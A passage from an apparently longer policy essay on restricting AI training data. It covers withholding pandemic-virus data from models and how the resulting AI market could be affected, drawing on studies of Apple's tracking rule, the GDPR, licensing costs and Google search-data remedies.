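The restriction's purpose also makes it easier to enforce in one respect. Chip controls must hold back a rival government and its largest companies, which have plenty of money and a strong reason to get around them. Pannu argues that a pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a state, because it would also threaten the state's own people, and that the main worry is small groups and individuals. They can't easily set up a laboratory to replace missing data, so even modest barriers might stop some of them. Rival governments would need to adopt similar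 rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them, but their shared interest in preventing a pandemic gives them a reason to do so.

But a leak of hazardous data may also matter more than a leak of data withheld to slow rivals. One successful attacker could cause a disaster, whereas a rival that obtains a little of the withheld data is still behind.

### What withholding data cannot prevent

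A model can use information that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions along with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the models did well. A chatbot that can search the web could find such a passage itself. The researchers reply that someone with the same search tool could read the passage without the model, so the model may add little. This is a good answer for a single fact in a single abstract, but a weaker one for a model that can find and combine results from hundreds of papers, which a person without scientific training could not do.

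This weakness can be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep hazardous knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database, which the model would consult only for trusted users such as vaccine researchers.

A capable model might also work out what its developer withheld. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model cannot gain a dangerous ability without closely related data. They concede that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and spread, and say they would have to revise their levels if models could learn enough from such data. Experiments so far give the assumption some support, because filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. But the largest of those models had only a few billion parameters, and none could reason at length or run experiments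 as the best current systems can.

Finally, the plan does not try to remove existing data from the internet, which Pannu says is not possible. The plan's value therefore depends on how much future experiments will add to what anyone can already download. They could add a lot, because governments, companies and foundations are preparing to spend billions of dollars on new biological datasets for AI. Once a laboratory publishes results from that work without restrictions, it will be too late to assign them a level.

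## Who gains when data becomes harder to get

Withholding data about pandemic viruses has little effect on the AI market, because companies do not compete on how much their models know about them. A broad restriction on ordinary training data, however, could decide which companies stay in business. Nobody has measured how a data restriction changes competition among AI developers, so any forecast has to draw on older cases. The two best-studied, Apple's tracking rule and European privacy law, mostly hurt small firms more than large ones. But in one market that economists followed, concentration rose after the European law took effect in May 2018, and most of the increase had disappeared by the end of that year.

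### Advantages for companies that already hold data

A ban on crawling does not affect the data a company collects from its own users, and a company with many users can easily ask them for more. LinkedIn resumed training on Hong Kong members' profiles by changing its policy and offering an opt-out. A startup that wanted similar data would first have to attract members.

A rule that exempts copies made before it also favors older companies. OpenAI has crawled text going back to 2013, and a company founded next year could not collect those pages if their owners had since blocked crawlers. Public archives such as Common Crawl narrow this gap, but they don't include the private collections that OpenAI has licensed. The advantage also shrinks for subjects where old pages go out of date.

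A large company can also spread the cost of lawyers and licenses over more revenue. Exclusive licenses favor the leading developer further, because it will pay extra to keep data from competitors. Suppose a medical publisher will sell its archive to only one developer. The leader would earn an extra $50 million from the archive and would lose $80 million if a newcomer used it to take the leader's customers, so the leader would pay up to $130 million. The newcomer would earn $60 million from the archive, so it would pay at most that much. The leader wins the auction even though the archive would improve the newcomer's product more. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. It may partly explain why AI developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a training environment as for non-exclusive access.

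Most of the known deals with publishers and websites are not exclusive. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed an agreement with Reddit that May. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon's 2025 deal with *The New York Times* at $20 million to $25 million a year.

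Even a non-exclusive data deal can leave other companies without access. In July 2024, 404 Media found that Google was the only major search engine still showing recent Reddit posts, because Reddit had blocked crawlers whose owners had not accepted its terms. Reddit denied that its deal with Google was the reason.

### How a restriction can hurt the leaders

The leading developers use the most outside data, so a limit on its volume could hold them back without affecting a small developer that lacks the compute to use all the text still available. The gap between them would then narrow.

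Large companies are also the most attractive to sue because they can pay large settlements, such as the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement over pirated books. Few startups have enough money to be worth suing, but a lawsuit is more dangerous for those that are sued. The legal-search startup ROSS closed years before the courts finished with its case, whereas Anthropic stayed in business after a settlement equal to what it spends on computing in a few weeks.

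The clearest winners from a restriction may be the people who own or sell data, rather than AI developers. Scarcity raises the price of the data still for sale, which benefits publishers, Reddit and vendors of expert-made tasks. A hospital group or engineering company with good private records could also bargain for a share in the models trained on them.

### Apple's rule and the businesses that advertise

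Apple's rule made Meta's advertising models worse at finding customers. *Digital Advertising and Market Structure* (Deisenroth, Manjeer and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affected the businesses that bought the ads. Three of the five researchers worked at Meta, and the team used the company's records on 1.4 million American advertisers. For each industry, they calculated what share of its earlier spending on Meta had gone to people who later refused tracking. The share ranged from about 31 percent in esports to 65 percent in clothing retail. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the most exposed tenth of industries with the least exposed tenth.

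Deisenroth and colleagues reported in May 2025 that advertising spending fell by about 28 percent in the exposed industries relative to the others, and that net exit from advertising on Meta rose by about half. The number of business establishments fell by 1 percent and prices rose by 2.9 percent. Small advertisers, roughly those spending less than $500,000 a year, fared worse than large ones.

The researchers conclude that digital advertising mainly enlarges markets. When it becomes less effective, sellers reach fewer people, some sellers close, and the rest can charge more. In theory, the opposite could happen if advertising mainly took customers from competitors. Weaker ads would then save every seller money, and higher profits would attract new companies.

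The evidence that markets became more concentrated is weaker than it first seemed. The original July 2024 summary reported an increase in market concentration, but the revised one reports fewer establishments. The government's statistics count each workplace as a separate establishment, so the count falls when a chain closes one shop, even though the number of competitors stays the same.

The two groups of industries also differ in ways unrelated to Apple. Clothing, baby products and coffee shops were among the most exposed, and telephone services and file storage were among the least. The pandemic and the supply shortages that followed affected these businesses very differently, which could affect the result because the estimated change is only 1 percent. The main estimates are averages over the period after the rule, so they do not show whether the number of establishments later recovered.

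Meta, the incumbent with the data, was one of the losers, yet it kept most of its customers. *Tracking-Based Advertising After Apple's App Tracking Transparency*, in discussing competition policy, points out that other advertising networks were poor substitutes even after Meta's ads had become much less effective. An incumbent can therefore lose valuable data and still keep its position if its rivals have nothing better to offer.

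Apple was better placed than Meta because Apple's rule did not count a company's use of its own data as tracking. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of each of 1,759 iPhone apps, one from before the new rules and one downloaded in October 2021, six months after tracking prompts became compulsory. The share of apps that sent Apple's advertising identifier over the internet fell from 26 percent to zero.

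Other tracking continued. The average app contained 3.6 tracking libraries (code from companies such as Google and Facebook), down from 3.7, and contacted 4.7 tracking domains when first opened, up from 4.0. Kollnig and colleagues also found that iPhones sent Apple permanent identifiers, including the phone's serial number, that other companies' apps could not read.

Kollnig and colleagues argue that Apple's tracking rule strengthens large companies with first-party data. Google can give a user a different identifier in each app and still link those identifiers, for example through an internet address or a Google account. A small data broker has no accounts to match. The argument is plausible, but the study examined what apps send and did not measure any company's market share. Its evidence on market share comes from press reports that Apple's share of mobile advertising had tripled.

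### Concentration after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, took effect on May 25, 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) directly measured market shares before and after that date among the outside vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and similar services. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly loaded more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

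One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17 percent more concentrated. Every kind of vendor lost business except those selling help with privacy compliance. Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase in concentration, but they did not need to win customers for their share to rise. Suppose 60 websites use a large vendor and 40 use small ones. If 3 sites drop the large vendor and 12 drop a small one, the large vendor's share rises from 60 percent to 67 percent (57 of 85).

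Most of the change was temporary, as the table shows.

| | One week after the law | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor use, all categories | −15% | Back to its earlier level |
| Concentration, all categories | +17% | Back to its earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

The recovery may have happened because small vendors adapted, and demand for their services had been growing for years. Or websites may have stopped worrying about enforcement, because regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. If so, strict enforcement would have made the concentration last. It did last longest in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

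The eventual fines fell mostly on large companies. France's regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million in December 2020, and fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000 the following summer. Websites still moved toward the leading companies in the first week, so those companies' advantages evidently outweighed the drawback of being easy targets.

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether large firms gained because users consent more readily to companies they know. Concentration rose about as much on sites that did not ask for consent, so the increase came from the websites' own choices. A website may keep Google because its product is better, or because a large vendor seems legally safer. Customers could choose AI models for the same reasons. Microsoft and OpenAI have promised since 2023 to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers, and a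 startup could not make that promise credibly.

### What smaller firms lost

A privacy law that removes some users from a small company's data can also make the remaining users easier to track, which offsets part of the harm. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied a company that predicts whether visitors to travel websites will buy something. They compared its data from major European countries with its data from countries outside the GDPR. In the short run, the company saw 12.5 percent fewer consumers under the GDPR, but the share of remaining consumers whom a website recognized again over time rose by 8 percent.

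The likely explanation is that many of the people who opted out had previously deleted their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, to protect their privacy. Someone who visits a site five times and deletes cookies between visits looks like five people who each came once. When that person opts out instead, five misleading records disappear. The company's predictions did not get significantly worse, and advertisers bid more for the consumers who did not opt out. The company's advertising revenue seems to have fallen, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

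Losing web pages might similarly benefit a developer if the pages were mostly spam. But publishers who opt out of AI training are more likely to be careful, so the remaining text could be worse on average.

The GDPR made data more expensive for ordinary businesses but added little to their total costs. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares European firms with American firms in the same industries, using records from a large cloud-computing company for 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing relative to the American firms. These reductions had not faded by then, unlike the increase in vendor concentration.

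Demirer and colleagues estimated from these changes that the law raised the cost of data by 22 percent on average. Total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because most firms spend little on data. Larger firms had smaller increases in the cost of data. The study excluded multinationals, so it can't show how companies like Google compared.

The firms in this study treated data and computing as complements, so when they had less data, they also used less computing. A frontier AI developer with spare chips can instead use more computing to make up for lost text. A data restriction could therefore widen the gap between large and small AI developers more than the GDPR widened the gap between large and small businesses.

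### A $500 million license bill

Suppose a law makes every developer of a general-purpose model buy the same package of licenses for $500 million a year. The frontier lab in the table spends as much as Anthropic did on compute and infrastructure in late 2026, annualized. The startup has MiniMax's budget for research and development compute, and the university's budget is invented. The last column shows a fee of 1.25 percent of each developer's spending, which would collect the same amount from the lab.

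| Developer | Annual spending | Fixed bill as a share of spending | Fee at 1.25% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $40 billion | 1.25% | $500 million |
| Startup | $141 million | 355% | $1.8 million |
| University | $10 million | 5,000% | $125,000 |

The fixed $500 million bill would delay the lab by only about three days if its spending on compute grows fourfold a year. The startup and the university could not train such a model. This is close to the worst result for someone who wants slower AI, since the best models arrive on schedule and the lab has fewer competitors.

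The percentage fee avoids most of that harm, but it doesn't slow the lab. To delay frontier AI development, a fee would have to be many times larger, or data owners would have to refuse to sell.

The example also exaggerates what a startup needs. Many companies build on open models trained by others, as LinkedIn did for its job search. They would need the full package only if the law also covered companies that adapt an existing model. A license requirement would therefore protect the leaders mainly from new developers that train large models from scratch.

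### The dispute over licensing and disclosure

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes mandatory licensing, arguing that only companies that own large archives or can afford to license them would then be able to develop AI.

The EFF's *California's A.B. 412* (2025) extends the argument to disclosure. The California bill, introduced in 2025, would require developers to document the copyrighted works in their training data and answer owners who ask about their own works. According to the EFF, developers have no practical way to check billions of web pages against copyright records, which do not provide searchable copies of the works. Large companies could hire people to handle the requests or buy licenses to avoid disputes, while small developers might give up.

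Rights holders reply that they can't enforce their rights, or even offer a license, if they don't know who used their work. Supporters of the bill include SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. Developers already pay for chips, electricity and engineers, and nobody proposes giving those away to help startups. Some small companies have trained models entirely on licensed or public domain material, and the nonprofit Fairly Trained certifies such models.

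The reply is good on fairness but weaker on competition. A startup can rent a few chips and pay only for those, but it may need separate agreements with thousands of publishers. Collective licenses, in which one organization sells rights for many owners at a price based on the buyer's size, would solve much of this problem. The statutory licensing that Shcherbakov and colleagues discuss would too, if the fee were a percentage of revenue.

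Whether the EFF's objection to disclosure holds depends on how much detail the law requires. Identifying every work is expensive for anyone, and the cost depends more on the size of the dataset than on the size of the company. The European Union's template requires less detail and lets small companies name fewer domains than large ones. A startup can afford to complete it, but many owners learn nothing from it about their own work.

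### Making incumbents share

A government worried about entrenchment can order an incumbent to share its data. Courts and regulators in the United States and Europe have tried this with Google's search data.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in general search. Sharma's *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (2026) explains that the remedies require Google to give qualified competitors access to its search index and to data on what users do. They do not cover advertising data. The obligations last six years, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

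Google appealed, and in February 2026 the Justice Department and a group of states also appealed a ruling that had imposed only modest limits on the company (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google has complained that the enforcers are demanding more than the judge intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

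The European rule explicitly covers AI companies. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share anonymized search data with rival search engines and with AI chatbots that can search the web, according to *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026). Recipients get daily records, including the user's approximate region, for five years at prices based on cost. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had wanted to remove more than 90 percent of the unique queries. That would have left rivals mostly with common searches, where they need the least help.

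On September 29, Google challenged the EU's data-sharing order in court, warning of "irreversible harm" (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). It also asked the court to suspend the order. According to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), the order would open the data to OpenAI as well as to search engines. A remedy aimed at Google could therefore strengthen OpenAI, another incumbent.

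In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google argues that the data sharing required by the American remedy would put users' privacy at risk and discourage competitors from building their own products. The privacy objection is serious, since a rare search can identify the person who typed it. The second has some force when a rival could collect the data itself, but a new search engine needs users before it can collect their clicks.

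### How much shared data would help

The best estimate for a large rival suggests that sharing Google's search data would change little. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal records from Microsoft's Bing to measure how its results for new queries improved as it collected more data. The click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of past searches. They estimate that if Bing had Google's data as well, the rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The researchers call this estimate speculative because it depends on strong assumptions. Three of them had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

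Their field experiment, with 2,354 desktop users, suggests that better results would not attract many people anyway. Reversing the order of Bing's ordinary search results for some participants lowered Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Experience with Bing mattered more. When they paid Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 58 percent did so, and a third of those chose to stay with Bing afterward. Google's position therefore seems to depend more on people never trying anything else than on its data.

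A smaller rival would gain more than Bing. In a logarithmic relationship, each doubling of the data adds the same amount. If Google has ten times as much data as Bing, the 1.3-point gain comes from 3.3 doublings, or about 0.4 points each. A newcomer with a thousandth of Google's data is ten doublings behind and would gain about 4 points, if the relationship holds over that range. This agrees with the earlier experiment on a small search engine, in which more data improved the results for rare queries, which made up 74 percent of the traffic.

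The AI equivalent would be an order to share chatbot conversations or expert-made tasks. It would help followers far more than leaders, and it might make leaders less willing to pay for new tasks that competitors would also receive. It would also spread capabilities faster, so a government that used it to repair the market damage from a data restriction would undo part of the restriction. Sharing only with universities and safety evaluators, on secure servers like those proposed for pathogen data, would avoid most of that conflict but wouldn't help startups.

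### Concentration and the pace of AI

Some people who want slower AI might welcome a more concentrated industry. A company without close rivals has less reason to rush a release and can more easily delay one for safety tests. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the new product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales.

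Joseph Schumpeter argued the opposite, that large companies with market power innovate more because they can afford to. If customers of failed startups moved to the leading labs, their payments would fund larger training runs.

Neither effect looks large when a restriction removes only small developers. If five companies with MiniMax's research budget closed and the leader captured an amount equal to their combined budgets, it would gain about $700 million a year, less than 2 percent of the frontier lab's spending in the earlier example. The leaders would not relax much either, since they mostly watch one another. One critic of the data tax thought fewer than five companies could win a race to AGI. A fixed license bill would leave all of them in the race. A restriction would reduce the pressure only if it forced out one of the leaders, which are the companies best able to survive it.

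Concentration could matter more for regulation. Sastry and colleagues list a concentrated supply chain as one reason compute is governable, and the same reasoning applies to developers. Inspectors can examine three laboratories much more thoroughly than thirty, and a dangerous dataset is less likely to leak if three developers hold it than if a hundred do. Fewer developers would also have to agree to slow down.

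But a government that depends on three companies for its most capable systems may find it hard to punish any of them. The companies would have more money for lobbying and fewer competitors willing to contradict them about what is technically possible.

The leading companies would also face less outside scrutiny. Fan and colleagues could test the effect of honoring crawler blocks, and O'Brien and colleagues could test filters for hazardous biology, because both teams had large amounts of text at no charge. If that text cost $500 million, nobody outside the leading companies could run such experiments. An exemption for noncommercial research, like Britain's, would protect this work. The exemption would have to limit the sharing of data with companies, or a developer could pay a university to collect data that the developer can't legally collect itself.
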